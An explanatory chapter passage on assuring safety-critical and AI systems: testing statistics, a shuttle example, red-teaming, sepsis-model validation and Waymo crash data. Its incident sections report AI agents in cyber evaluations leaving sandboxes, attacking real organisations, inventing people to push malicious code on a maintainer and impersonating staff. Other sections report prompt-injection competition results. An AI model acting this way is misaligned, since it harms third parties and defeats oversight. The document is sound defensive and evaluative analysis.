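Rushby's suggested limit for fatal accidents came to about 1 in 10 million hours. To support that limit with driving evidence alone, the operator would need 30 million hours without a fatal accident, and the fleet of fifty would take 150 years to drive them.

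Such limits are not absurdly strict. Some equipment on civil aircraft must fail catastrophically no more than once per billion hours. Even at that rate, according to Littlewood and Strigini, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) gives the example of a system with a 1-in-a-billion chance of failing during a 10-hour mission. It would fail on average once in 10 billion hours. Testers running 10,000 copies at once would still wait an average of 114 years for the first failure.

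They also examined a possible shortcut, in which testers fix each fault as it appears, plot the falling failure rate and extend the line. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If the line continued, the program would reach the target after 23 fixes, but finding the last of those faults would take about 340,000 years.

Littlewood and Strigini explain that reliability improves more slowly as testing continues because frequent faults show up early and the ones that remain are rare. In a command-and-control system they analysed, the average time between failures grew 3.6-fold from the 40th failure to the 130th, while total testing time grew nearly 12-fold. A fix can also introduce a new fault worse than the old one.

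One formula estimates the chance that a system will keep running without failure when all we know is that it has already run for a time t₀ without one. The chance that it runs for a further time t is t₀/(t₀ + t). If the shuttle fleet completes a 2,000-hour pilot without a failure, its chance of then completing a year of 200,000 hours without one is 2,000/202,000, or about 1%.

So testing alone can't support the strictest claims. But it goes too far to conclude, as some people have, that engineers should stop putting numbers on software reliability. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) argues that quantifying it is possible in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, reject the fixed limits that others had attributed to them, such as 1 failure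 in 10,000 demands. The level of reliability that engineers can demonstrate depends on the system and on how much testing they can do. Cheaper computers now make very long simulated tests possible, but the main doubt is then whether the simulation and the oracle are right.

Evidence from before the test can also help. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) calculated how far automated cars must drive without a death to support the claim that they are as safe as human drivers.

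| Starting point | Miles without a death |
|---|---|
| Standard calculation, no earlier evidence | 275 million |
| 90% confident beforehand that the cars are 100 times safer than people | 69 million |
| 10% confident beforehand of the same thing | 476 million |

The method assumes the worst case consistent with what the assessor believes, so weak confidence gives a higher figure than the standard calculation. The result therefore depends on whether somebody can justify the 90%. Zhao and colleagues suggest that much of the justification could come from simple, verified safety subsystems, such as the shuttle's guard.

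Rushby's slides, *Assurance For Increasingly Autonomous (IA) Safety Critical Systems*, describe how a claim can be extended as a fleet grows. A new aircraft type enters service with only a few aircraft, so the first evidence has to cover perhaps six months of flying. Those six months then support a claim about the next six, when more aircraft are flying. This seems reasonable if the operator is willing to ground the fleet when something goes wrong, but it also relies on confidence that the design is free of faults, which is hard to justify for a learned component.

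### What breaks the calculation

The 3/n rule assumes the trials are independent. Suppose 100 actors make the 30,000 crossings, 300 each. If whether perception misses someone depends entirely on how that person looks, the engineers have effectively run 100 trials, and the upper bound is 3 in 100.

A long run of passes can be less reassuring if the tests might not be independent. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, consider an assessor who suspects they may be dependent. As passes accumulate, the assessor's confidence rises and then falls, because it becomes more plausible that the tests are too easy or that the oracle misses failures. In some cases, the assessor would be more confident after seeing a few failures than after seeing none.

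Confidence doesn't fall in this way if the system may be completely free of faults, but it still has an upper limit. For example, an assessor might be 70% sure that a simple reactor-protection system has no faults, and 10% sure that the trials are positively dependent, meaning that one pass makes the next more likely. Under Salako and Zhao's cautious method, the assessor's confidence that the failure probability is at most 1 in 10,000 then can't exceed 0.7/(0.7 + 0.1), or 87.5%, however many trials the system passes.

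AI developers' published results often don't fit the 3/n rule. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined a small selection of such reports. OpenAI's result came from repeated attempts at one task, while Anthropic used Pass@30, which counts a task as solved if any of 30 attempts succeeds. Neither count is a number of independent trials. A reported failure rate of 0% is also ambiguous if the developer doesn't give the number of trials. It could mean 0 failures in 20 trials, with an upper bound of 14%, or 4 in 1,000 after rounding, with an upper bound of about 0.9%.

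The scenarios also have to resemble real use. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) proposes certifying, before release, an upper limit on an AI system's probability of failure. The limit applies only to inputs within a stated domain, and the system also needs a way to detect inputs outside it. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026), which studies similar certificates for agents that carry out multi-step tasks, warns that they rest on assumptions that audits don't test. The calculation is meaningless if an attacker chooses the inputs.

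A bound applies only to the version that the engineers tested. In Zhao and colleagues' example, a car has driven 69 million miles without a death when its maker releases a new version. If the assessor is 99% confident that the new version is no worse, the new version must drive another 19 million miles. At 80% confidence it must drive 170 million, more than the original version needed, because the assessor's strong belief about safety was about the old version.

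The shuttle would run into this problem quickly. If the operator retrains the perception model every month, each version meets about 1,700 demands on the street before the next one replaces it. Even with no failures, that supports an upper limit of only about 1 in 560 on the version's failure rate per demand.

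## Searching for vulnerabilities an adversary could use

These calculations all assume that failures happen by chance, but an attacker looks for them. Suppose one crossing in a million triggers a flaw in the shuttle's software. A set of 30,000 random tests would have only about a 3% chance of triggering it. With 20,000 demands a year across the fleet, the flaw would appear by chance about once in 50 years. An attacker who knows how to trigger it could do so every day on all fifty shuttles, because the shuttles run the same software.

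Even an unreliable attack can be dangerous, because the attacker can repeat it. If each attempt has a 1% chance of working, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts works is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. If the operator notices and blocks the attacker after ten attempts, the chance falls to about 10%. That reduces the risk about as much as making each of the 100 attempts ten times less likely to work. These figures hold only if the attempts are independent, so an attacker who learns from each failure will have a higher chance of success.

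### From the attacker's goals to a retest

Engineers start by listing what an attacker could reach and what the attacker might want. They then decide how many people and how much time and money to assume the attacker has. Without that limit, they can't tell when they have searched enough, because an attacker with unlimited resources will probably find something.

| What the attacker can reach | What they might want | Budget to plan for |
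|---|---|---|
| The street in front of the cameras | To make the shuttle stop, or fail to stop | One person, one week, household materials |
| The remote supervisor's connection | To give false orders or watch the video | Four people, three months, £20,000 |
| The supplier of training images | To plant a weakness in the next version | One employee with six months' access |

Training data is easy to overlook when searching for vulnerabilities. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) said in October 2025 that attacks on training data may be easier than people had believed.

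The engineers can also use the budget to set a target. Suppose they expect an attacker on the street to get 100 tries before somebody reports it, and they accept at most a 5% chance that any of them works. Each try can then have at most about a 1 in 2,000 chance of success. By the 3/n rule, the testers would need about 6,000 failed attempts in a row to show that the rate is that low, and the result would cover only attacks like the ones they tried.

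Automated search can make that many attempts quickly when the target is software. In fuzzing, a program feeds another program huge numbers of strange or damaged inputs and checks for crashes and broken rules. At 1,000 inputs a second, it would find a one-in-a-million flaw after about 17 minutes on average. On a track, at two minutes a test, the same search would take almost four years. The engineers can speed up a simulated search by using the margin from the shuttle's specification. The program keeps the inputs that leave the least room between the shuttle and a person, and tries variations on them. Unlike adaptive stress testing, this search doesn't need to favour likely events, because an attacker can arrange unlikely ones.

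Human red teams, people who attack a system on its owner's behalf, are better than programs at working out what is worth attacking and at combining small weaknesses. Once they have found an attack, a program can generate thousands of variations. But AI agents now do some of the human red team's work.

After fixing the vulnerabilities they found, the engineers have to test again with attackers who know about the fix. If the red team replays its 40 recorded attacks and they all fail, this shows only that the fix stops those 40. A real attacker will notice that the old attack has stopped working and change it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that stronger attacks, adapted to each defence, got past defences meant to protect language models.

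Old attacks are also a poor test of a different system. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections*, He and Zharmagambetov (2026) published 95 attacks that had worked on the Qwen model but on none of the closed models in their study. Any of those closed models would get a perfect score if its developer tested it on this list, even if other attacks worked on it. The organisers plan new competitions every quarter, partly because such lists go out of date.

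### Weaknesses in the model, the software and the tools

A red team should record whether each weakness is in the learned component, in the software around it or in a tool that an agent may call, such as a browser. A weakness in the learned component may need retraining, while a patch may be enough for the surrounding software and tighter permissions may be enough for a tool.

The best-measured weakness in learned components is indirect prompt injection, which affects agents that read emails, documents or code. An outsider puts instructions in that material, and the agent may follow them as if its user had given them. Two public competitions measured how often attacks on agents succeed. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes the first, which was held with AISI's involvement and included both indirect attacks and direct ones, in which the attacker talks to the agent.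 The second, described by He and Zharmagambetov, used only indirect attacks and tested whether they could change an agent's behaviour without the user noticing.

| | 2025 challenge | 2026 competition |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Attempts | About 1.8 million | 272,000 |
| Successes | Over 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Attempts per success | About 29 | About 31 |

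The last row doesn't show how much agents improved in a year, because the tasks, models and rules for success all differed. The differences between models are more informative. In 2026, attack success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If attempts were independent, an attacker would need 8 for an even chance against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 139 against Claude Opus 4.5. The lower rate is a real improvement against someone attacking a single agent by hand. But an attacker who sends one email to 10,000 people whose agents fall for it 0.5% of the time would still get into about 50 accounts.

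Repeated attempts also made attacks much more successful in the 2025 challenge. With one subset of the attacks, a single query made models break their rules for 20% to 60% of the behaviours tested, and ten queries raised this to close to 100% for most models.

OpenAI provides the clearest case of searching the surrounding software for vulnerabilities. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI cut back the connections that models in training could use to reach the internet, keeping some for purposes such as logging. It then had AI agents attack the remaining services, and they found vulnerabilities in almost every one, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. Some agents got out of their isolated environments, and others passed messages between machines that should have been separate. OpenAI announced this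 in October. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* reports that the search used hundreds of billions of tokens, the word fragments that language models process. Some of the flaws were in widely used open-source software, so OpenAI contributed repairs to those projects.

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) describes how a US government team, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), attacked ChatGPT Agent, a product that can use websites on a person's behalf. CAISI found two vulnerabilities that, under certain circumstances, would have let an attacker take control of the computer systems the agent could access in that session and impersonate the user on other sites where they had logged in. The complete attack worked about half the time. The joint work took place in July, and OpenAI published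 the findings on 12 September.

CAISI first thought these two vulnerabilities were useless to an attacker because other protections stood in the way. They became serious only when the team combined them with a way of hijacking the AI model. A software tester and a model tester working separately might each have reported only a minor fault, so the red team should spend some of its time attacking the whole system.

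### Reporting what the attackers did

"The red team found no critical issues" could describe an afternoon's work or a year's. A useful report gives the attempts, the successes, the effort and the coverage. For the shuttle, it might contain this:

| Part attacked | Attempts | Successes | Separate flaws | Effort | Not covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | 1,500 | 12 | 2 | 6 person-weeks | Night, rain |
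| Message-handling software | 400 million | 3 | 1 | 5 days on one computer | Update server |
| Supervisor's connection | 200 | 0 | 0 | 2 person-weeks | Dishonest employees |

Finding no successful attack on the supervisor's connection is weak evidence that it is secure, because an attack that works 1% of the time would have a 13% chance of failing 200 times in a row. The 12 successful attacks on perception exploited only two flaws.

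The success rate of 12 in 1,500, or 0.8%, also depends on how the testers spent their time. If they had repeated one working attack all week, the rate would be far higher for the same shuttle. Prizes can have a similar effect. *The Attacker Moves Second* describes a competition that paid $200 for the shortest successful attack on each challenge, which gave people a reason to attack challenges that somebody had already solved.

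The report must also define a successful attack. In that competition, an attack counted only if the agent carried out the attacker's task and also finished the user's. The study's automated attacks only had to get the agent to carry out the attacker's task, so a higher success rate wouldn't by itself show that they were better.

### Two tests that reached real people

Testers run an agent in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, to keep its actions from affecting anything real. Two disclosures in the summer of 2026 showed how this can fail.

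AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a test in which seven models tried to break into simulated networks over 122 runs. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm, but said that several cases came close and that avoiding harm depended on people being vigilant.

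Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in 9 of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other 2, in 1 of its 35 runs. These rates are hard to extrapolate because the runs weren't independent. One agent left public messages that later agents found and used. AISI had also switched off the developers' usual filters.

The behaviour began on 25 July, and AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual data transfers on 28 July. Staff stopped every run within an hour of that alert. Monitoring designed for the test might have alerted them early enough to avoid most of the three-day delay.

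Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes break-ins that took longer to discover. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found six in which Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations. In one incident, the model reached a database with several hundred rows of a company's live data. In another, the model published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems. The earliest incidents dated from April, but Anthropic didn't identify them until 24 July. The two organisations it managed to contact hadn't noticed the break-ins.

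Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access. This was false because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that provided the test environment. Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a model failure. A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) placed more of the blame on the models. It preliminarily found that they had explained away signs that the targets were real, and had been willing to do harm to finish a narrow task.

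Anthropic also admitted that it had generally reviewed only a sample of test transcripts, after the tests had run. With six bad runs among 141,006, a 1% sample would have about a 6% chance of including at least one, and a 10% sample would have a 47% chance.

### A hazard analysis for the test itself

The two organisations had made different mistakes. Anthropic's internet connection was accidental, and someone could have discovered it before the first run by trying to reach an outside website. AISI had allowed internet access on purpose to make the test resemble a real attack, so a check of the configuration would have found nothing wrong. AISI says that it had accepted the risk for earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. It needed a new hazard analysis of what a more capable agent might do with the connection.

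A test environment needs its own hazard analysis, repeated whenever the system under test becomes more capable, and a check by somebody who didn't build it. Suppose the shuttle's red team plans to attack the supervisor's connection on a closed track. If the test vehicle uses the same server as the fleet, a false order could stop a shuttle full of passengers across town, so it needs its own server. Before the first attack, someone outside the team should send a harmless order from the test server and confirm that no other shuttle receives it. The engineers also have to remove any deliberately weakened software before the vehicle returns to service.

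Anthropic now asks outside testers to follow similar practices. They should verify the isolation before every evaluation, and have the model itself look for ways out under close supervision, ideally inside a second sandbox. They should also confirm that the task is solvable, because agents that can't complete a task often look for other routes. In some of AISI's runs, a faulty prompt had led the agent to believe it could succeed only by going beyond the intended task. A monitor given the permitted scope should end the run if the agent leaves it.

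Anthropic also wants prompts to say "You should not access the internet" instead of claiming that there is no access. This has no drawback and removes a false belief, but testers shouldn't rely on it. The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* (2026) reports that when AISI replayed part of its incident and told the model that its target was a real person unconnected with the test, the rate of attacks did not fall. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* (Kumari, 2026) reports that in Anthropic's own replays, Mythos 5 started the attack 83% of the time, compared with 0–13% for three other models. Both sets of replays began partway through the task, so they show that a warning can fail once an agent has committed to a plan, but not that a clear limit at the start would have failed. This is a good reason to put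 the limits in the network, where the model's reasoning can't change them.

Stricter isolation makes tests less realistic. OpenAI now trains its most advanced models on a stored copy of the web, but some monitoring and testing still needs outside connections. AISI paused its highest-risk tests. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that it resumed most of its work around 1 October with tighter network controls and live monitoring. Other testers still had trouble that month. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* (2026) reports three events in which agents from another company's evaluation probed its site and impersonated staff, though they reached no private data.

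Besides the software and hardware versions, testers should record how the test environment was configured for every run. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* recounts how Irregular traced its customers' public disclosures to a single fault in one test scenario. It suggests asking any evaluator whether, if it discovered such a fault three months later, it could identify which of a customer's runs the fault had affected. The shuttle's red team could identify the affected runs if it recorded with every attack the server address and the name of the person who checked the isolation.

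## Validating the system where it will be used

Red-team attacks and staged crossings can show how the shuttle behaves on a closed track with paid participants. Engineers have to validate it in its real setting to find out whether it serves the people on its route. They first state what the system is for and what it would replace, check that their measure reflects the outcome people want, and compare the simulator with reality. They then run the system in shadow mode, where it makes decisions but nothing acts on them, and release it in stages with rules for when to stop. When the setting changes, they repeat the steps that the change affects.

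### The intended use and the comparator

The shuttle's intended use might be "to let residents, including wheelchair users, reach the clinic, the school and the station without a car". This is broader than the specification. A shuttle could meet every braking requirement and still stop 200 metres from the clinic door.

The comparator is whatever people would otherwise use, usually a person doing the same job, and the choice of comparator can reverse the conclusion. The city's limit is 1 pedestrian strike per 100,000 hours. Suppose a human-driven minibus serves the route, and such buses hit one person per 200,000 hours. A shuttle that exactly meets its limit would hit people twice as often. Suppose instead that there is no bus, and each hour of shuttle service replaces ten hours of driving in private cars, which hit one person per 500,000 hours. The same shuttle would then halve the number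 of strikes.

The natural baseline for a system that advises a person is the same person working without the advice. Developers often omit this comparison, as they did for a widely used hospital model.

### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a dangerous response to infection that damages the organs, and patients do better when treatment starts early. Epic Systems, a US hospital software company, offered a model that calculated each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes and alerted staff when the score was high. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the probability that the model gives a patient who develops sepsis a higher score than one who doesn't, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

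In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), Wong, Otles and colleagues tested the model on 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's hospitals and reported an AUC of 0.63.

| Hospital stays, December 2018 to October 2019 | Number |
|---|---|
| All | 38,455 |
| With sepsis | 2,552 |
| With an alert | 6,971 |
| With sepsis and an alert | 843 |
| With sepsis and an alert, but no timely antibiotics | 183 |

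The model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases (67%). Staff would have had to examine about 8 patients with alerts to find one with sepsis, and about 38 to find one whom doctors weren't already treating in time. The second number better measures what the hospital gained, because an alert about a patient already on antibiotics changes little.

The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* attributes the gap between the two AUCs to different definitions of sepsis. Epic identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use differently, and dated its onset to when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model can do well on that measure by detecting that a doctor already suspects sepsis. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the government's and excluded scores from after the clinician intervened. Karandeep Singh, a member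 of the team, said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but its definition wasn't clinically meaningful. Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports that Epic disputed the study.

A later study, *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024), also found that the first version performed poorly in two Houston emergency departments. The model caught 14.7% of sepsis cases within the recommended six-hour window, and half the alerts for patients with sepsis came after the sepsis had begun. Ostermayer's team argue that such a model must be tested against clinicians working unaided to show that it adds value.

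In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model, which hospitals can train on their own patients' data. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested both versions on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems. The new version's AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. For predictions made before clinicians showed signs of suspecting sepsis, the new version's AUC was still 0.80 to 0.90. However, hospitals would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that developed within 12 hours. As of August 2025, more than 100 organisations were still using the old version.

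The definition of sepsis still affects the result. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) applied three established definitions to the same 198,494 visits. The definitions yielded 2,366, 3,881 and 5,832 cases, and the AUC of the model's second version was 0.94, 0.85 and 0.89 respectively. A hospital should therefore choose the definition that fits its purpose before it sees the scores.

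None of these studies measured whether patients recovered more often. MetroHealth, a health system in Cleveland, came closer by randomly assigning patients to care with or without the alerts. It reported better outcomes with the alerts, according to *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research*, a Healthcare IT News interview with an Epic employee. MetroHealth used the first version of the model. The alerts went to pharmacists as well as doctors, and staff found them fairly unobtrusive. So a mediocre model may help if the people who receive its alerts can act on them. Such trials are rare. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* (Mirugwe, 2026) reports that 96.4% of AI medical devices in the US gained clearance through a route that did not involve clinical trial evidence.

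### Checking the simulator against the track

The shuttle's engineers want to use simulated crossings as evidence, so they have to validate the simulator too. They take scenarios they didn't use to build the simulator and run each one both in simulation and on the track. Suppose that in 40 pairs of runs, the real shuttle stops on average 0.4 metres closer to the dummy than the simulated one, and the difference has a standard deviation of 0.3 metres. A simulated gap of 2.3 metres would then probably mean a real gap of about 1.9 metres, which breaks the 2-metre rule. The engineers can correct the simulator and repeat the comparison on new scenarios, or they can require a simulated gap of at least 2 + 0.4 + 2 × 0.3 = 3 metres.

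Track testing works better for brakes than for perception. *Perspectives on Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) points out that physical behaviour is usually continuous, so a small change in speed makes a small change in stopping distance. If the shuttle stops in time at one speed, it will also do so at lower speeds under the same conditions. A few track runs therefore tell engineers a lot about the speeds they didn't try. Software decisions don't have this continuity, so a small change in conditions can lead to a very different decision.

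To check the simulated camera images, the engineers can recreate 1,000 real scenes in the simulator and run the perception system on both the real and simulated images. Suppose it misses the person in 20 real scenes and 20 simulated ones. The miss rates match, but if only 2 scenes appear in both groups, 18 of the 20 simulated failures don't occur with the real images. Fixing those 18 would probably do little to protect real pedestrians.

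Engineers can also compare simulation results with those of a different method. Farrell and colleagues describe a robot that hands table legs to a person assembling a table. Its engineers checked the handover with both formal verification and simulated tests, so a disagreement between the results could expose an error in the formal model or the simulation.

### Running in shadow mode

In shadow mode, engineers fit the shuttle's sensors and software to a minibus that a person drives around the route. The software decides when it would brake, and a computer records the decision, but only the driver controls the minibus. Suppose 2,000 hours bring 200 demands, and in 12 of them the software would have braked later than the driver. After reviewing the recordings, the engineers decide that the driver was overcautious in 9 cases and the software was dangerously late in 3. That is a failure rate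 of 1.5%, or 150 times the permitted 1 in 10,000. The engineers have found, without anyone getting hurt, that the shuttle clearly isn't ready.

The recording becomes less useful after the first disagreement. Once the driver brakes, the pedestrian reacts to the driver, so nobody learns what would have happened if the software had been in control. People may also behave differently around a vehicle with a driver, for example by making eye contact before they cross.

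Hospitals can run a model in shadow mode by hiding its alerts from staff. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, a preprint, studied three hospitals near Boston that ran Epic's second version this way, without training it on their own patients. The results depended heavily on how the researchers counted:

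| How the researchers judged the model | AUC | False alerts per true alert |
|---|---|---|
| By one peak score for each hospital stay | 0.86 | 6 |
| By repeated predictions, each checked against the next 8 hours | 0.62 | 24 |
| As above, with further alerts muted for 8 hours after each alert | 0.53 | Not given |

Muting is a common way to spare staff from repeated alarms. In this study, it made the model perform little better than chance, probably because early false alarms silenced later alerts that mattered. A hospital that looked only at the first row might have deployed the model with muting and expected it to work well.

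Shadow mode also prevents the system from influencing its own results. A live alert may prompt a doctor to order the tests and antibiotics that researchers later count as signs of sepsis, which makes the model look more accurate. Wong and Currey's team list this as a possible bias in their study. But a silent trial can't show whether staff would respond to the alerts, so the alerts eventually have to go live.

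### Releasing in stages

The operator should write the rules for pausing before the release, because once the shuttle is running, every day of a pause costs money. A plan might look like this:

| Stage | Service | Pause if |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Two shuttles, each with an attendant who can brake | An attendant has to prevent a strike |
| 2 | Ten shuttles with remote supervision | There is a strike, or 8 near misses in three months |
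| 3 | Fifty shuttles | There is a strike, or 35 near misses in three months |

If there are 50 near misses for every strike, a shuttle that exactly meets its limit has one near miss per 2,000 hours. Ten shuttles that each run 3,000 hours a year run 7,500 hours in total in three months, so the operator should expect about 3.75 near misses. Even at that rate, chance would produce 8 or more in about 4% of such periods. If the true rate were twice as high, the rule would trigger a pause in about 48% of periods, and if it were three times as high, in about 87%.

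Even a doubling of the danger therefore takes a long time to detect with a small fleet. At stage 3, where each shuttle runs 4,000 hours a year, the operator should expect 25 near misses in three months. A limit of 35 would cause false alarms about as often as the stage 2 limit, but would detect a doubling almost every time. The operator gets this better detection only after putting five times as many shuttles on the street.

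The rule about strikes will sometimes stop an acceptable service. Ten shuttles that exactly meet the limit have about a 26% chance of at least one strike in a year. The city should know this in advance so it treats a pause as time to investigate, not as proof that the shuttle is unsafe. The operator also needs a fallback, such as an earlier version it can restore, as OpenAI did after its sycophantic update.

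A company can also suspend a service before anyone gets hurt. In May 2026 Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, suspended its freeway service in Phoenix and other cities to improve how its cars handled construction sites. Federal data included no Waymo incidents linked to freeway construction in Phoenix, according to *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*, an article on the Arizona news site tucson.com.

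### How long it takes to gather enough exposure

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organisation RAND calculated in *Driving to Safety* (2016) how far driverless cars would have to drive to show that they are no deadlier than human drivers. Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles. By the 3/n rule, driverless cars would have to drive this far without a death to show with 95% confidence that their rate is no higher:

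n = 3 / (1.09 / 100,000,000) ≈ 275 million miles

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years. A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Showing that the cars are safer than human drivers takes much longer if the advantage is small. If they are 20% safer, the fleet would need to drive more than 10 billion miles to have a good chance of showing it.

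The shuttle has the same difficulty on a smaller scale. Observing 30,000 demands without a failure would take 300,000 hours in service. Ten shuttles, each running 3,000 hours a year, would need 10 years to reach that total, and the engineers would have replaced the software many times by then.

Shadow mode can shorten the wait because it doesn't require driverless vehicles. If 200 human-driven buses on similar streets carried the software for 3,000 hours a year, they would cover 300,000 hours in six months. The engineers could also count near misses instead of strikes, but they would need evidence that the two rise and fall together. A software update could halve the near misses at junctions without making the shuttle any less likely to hit someone who steps out from behind a van.

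### Waymo's crash figures

Waymo now has more than enough miles to compare ordinary crashes. Its safety data cover 271 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area, through June 2026. The counts include crashes other people caused.

| Type of crash | Fewer than human drivers | Crashes avoided | Rough 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or worse | 95% | 55 | 85–99% |
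| Any injury | 82% | 841 | 79–85% |
| Any airbag deployed | 82% | 357 | 78–86% |
| Pedestrian injured | 93% | 86 | 84–97% |

The intervals follow from Waymo's published percentages and differences. For instance, a 95% reduction amounting to 55 fewer serious crashes implies that human drivers would have had about 58 and Waymo had about 3. Counts as small as 3 vary a lot by chance, so the first interval is wide. The real uncertainty is larger than these intervals show, because they don't include any error in the human figure.

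Waymo builds its human benchmark from police crash reports and mileage in the areas where it operates. Auto.cz's *Waymo hlásí o 82 % méně nehod se zraněním* says the company adjusts for location and road type and excludes freeways. Waymo also adds an estimate of injury crashes that people don't report to the police, since it has to report its own. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* puts this correction at 32%. Without it, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 75% instead of 82%, so the conclusion that Waymo has fewer injury crashes doesn't depend on the correction. Waymo acknowledges that the cities where it operates have almost no snow and that it can't match every condition, such as the time of day.

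In July 2026, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, independently compared Waymo's crash rate with human drivers', using 50 million Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. Crashes with injuries were 81% less frequent, close to Waymo's own figure. But in Austin, according to Clubic, Waymo's overall crash rate was 4% higher than human drivers'. The study supports Waymo's general claim, although it covers less than a fifth of the miles and none of the most recent ones.

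Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports that some critics object to comparing new cars with expensive sensors against an average that includes old cars and distracted drivers. They think much of the benefit may come from automatic emergency braking, which a human driver could also have. The average is useful to somebody choosing between a Waymo and an ordinary taxi, but a city deciding whether to subsidise driverless taxis or automatic emergency braking needs a comparison with new human-driven cars.

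David Harkey, president of the IIHS, said that current data collection isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion. Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, warned that overall statistics can be used as publicity and to play down unusual failures. A system can achieve an 82% reduction and still have a serious specific fault, such as Waymo's trouble with stopped school buses.

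Deaths remain harder to assess. Waymo's 271 million miles are nearly the 275 million in Kalra and Paddock's calculation, but that figure applies only if there are no deaths. The tucson.com article describes at least one, in September 2025, when a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo vehicle, fell, and was hit by another car. Waymo may not have been at fault, but its comparison counts crashes regardless of fault. Clubic reports that the company doesn't yet have enough miles to analyse fatal crashes separately. The national death rate is also a poor benchmark for city streets because it includes freeways and country roads.

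### When the setting changes

Evidence from one place may not apply in another, even if nobody changes the system. To catch 60% of sepsis cases with Epic's second version, the University of Michigan needed to set the alert at a score of 14, while Emory Healthcare in Georgia needed 37. If Michigan had copied Emory's setting, it would have caught fewer cases.

The equipment around a system can also affect how well it works. Mirugwe describes an eye-disease detector that found 87% of cases in its original validation but only 60–80% in public clinics in northern India. At worst, it correctly cleared only 14% of healthy people. This was partly because the clinics' routine cameras took poorer images than those used in the validation.

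Conditions can also change at a site where the system already works. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared alerts from Epic's sepsis model before and during the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. Total alerts rose by 43%, according to EHRIntelligence, even though hospitals had cancelled planned operations and had fewer patients. The researchers didn't measure accuracy, so the extra alerts may have been justified because patients were sicker. Either way, staff had more alerts to deal with, and the usual response to a sepsis alert assumed a bacterial infection rather than a viral one such as COVID-19.

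Suppose the shuttle's operator adds a second route past a hospital, where 1 in 10 people crossing the road use a wheelchair, instead of 1 in 100. A component that misses 1 in 200 wheelchair users will then miss 50 per 100,000 crossings, more than eight times its total allowance of 6. The braking tests still apply if the road surface and slope are similar, but the engineers have to repeat the count of people crossing, the perception tests and the shadow running. They won't foresee every change, so they also need alarms for drift.

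### Benchmarks and real work

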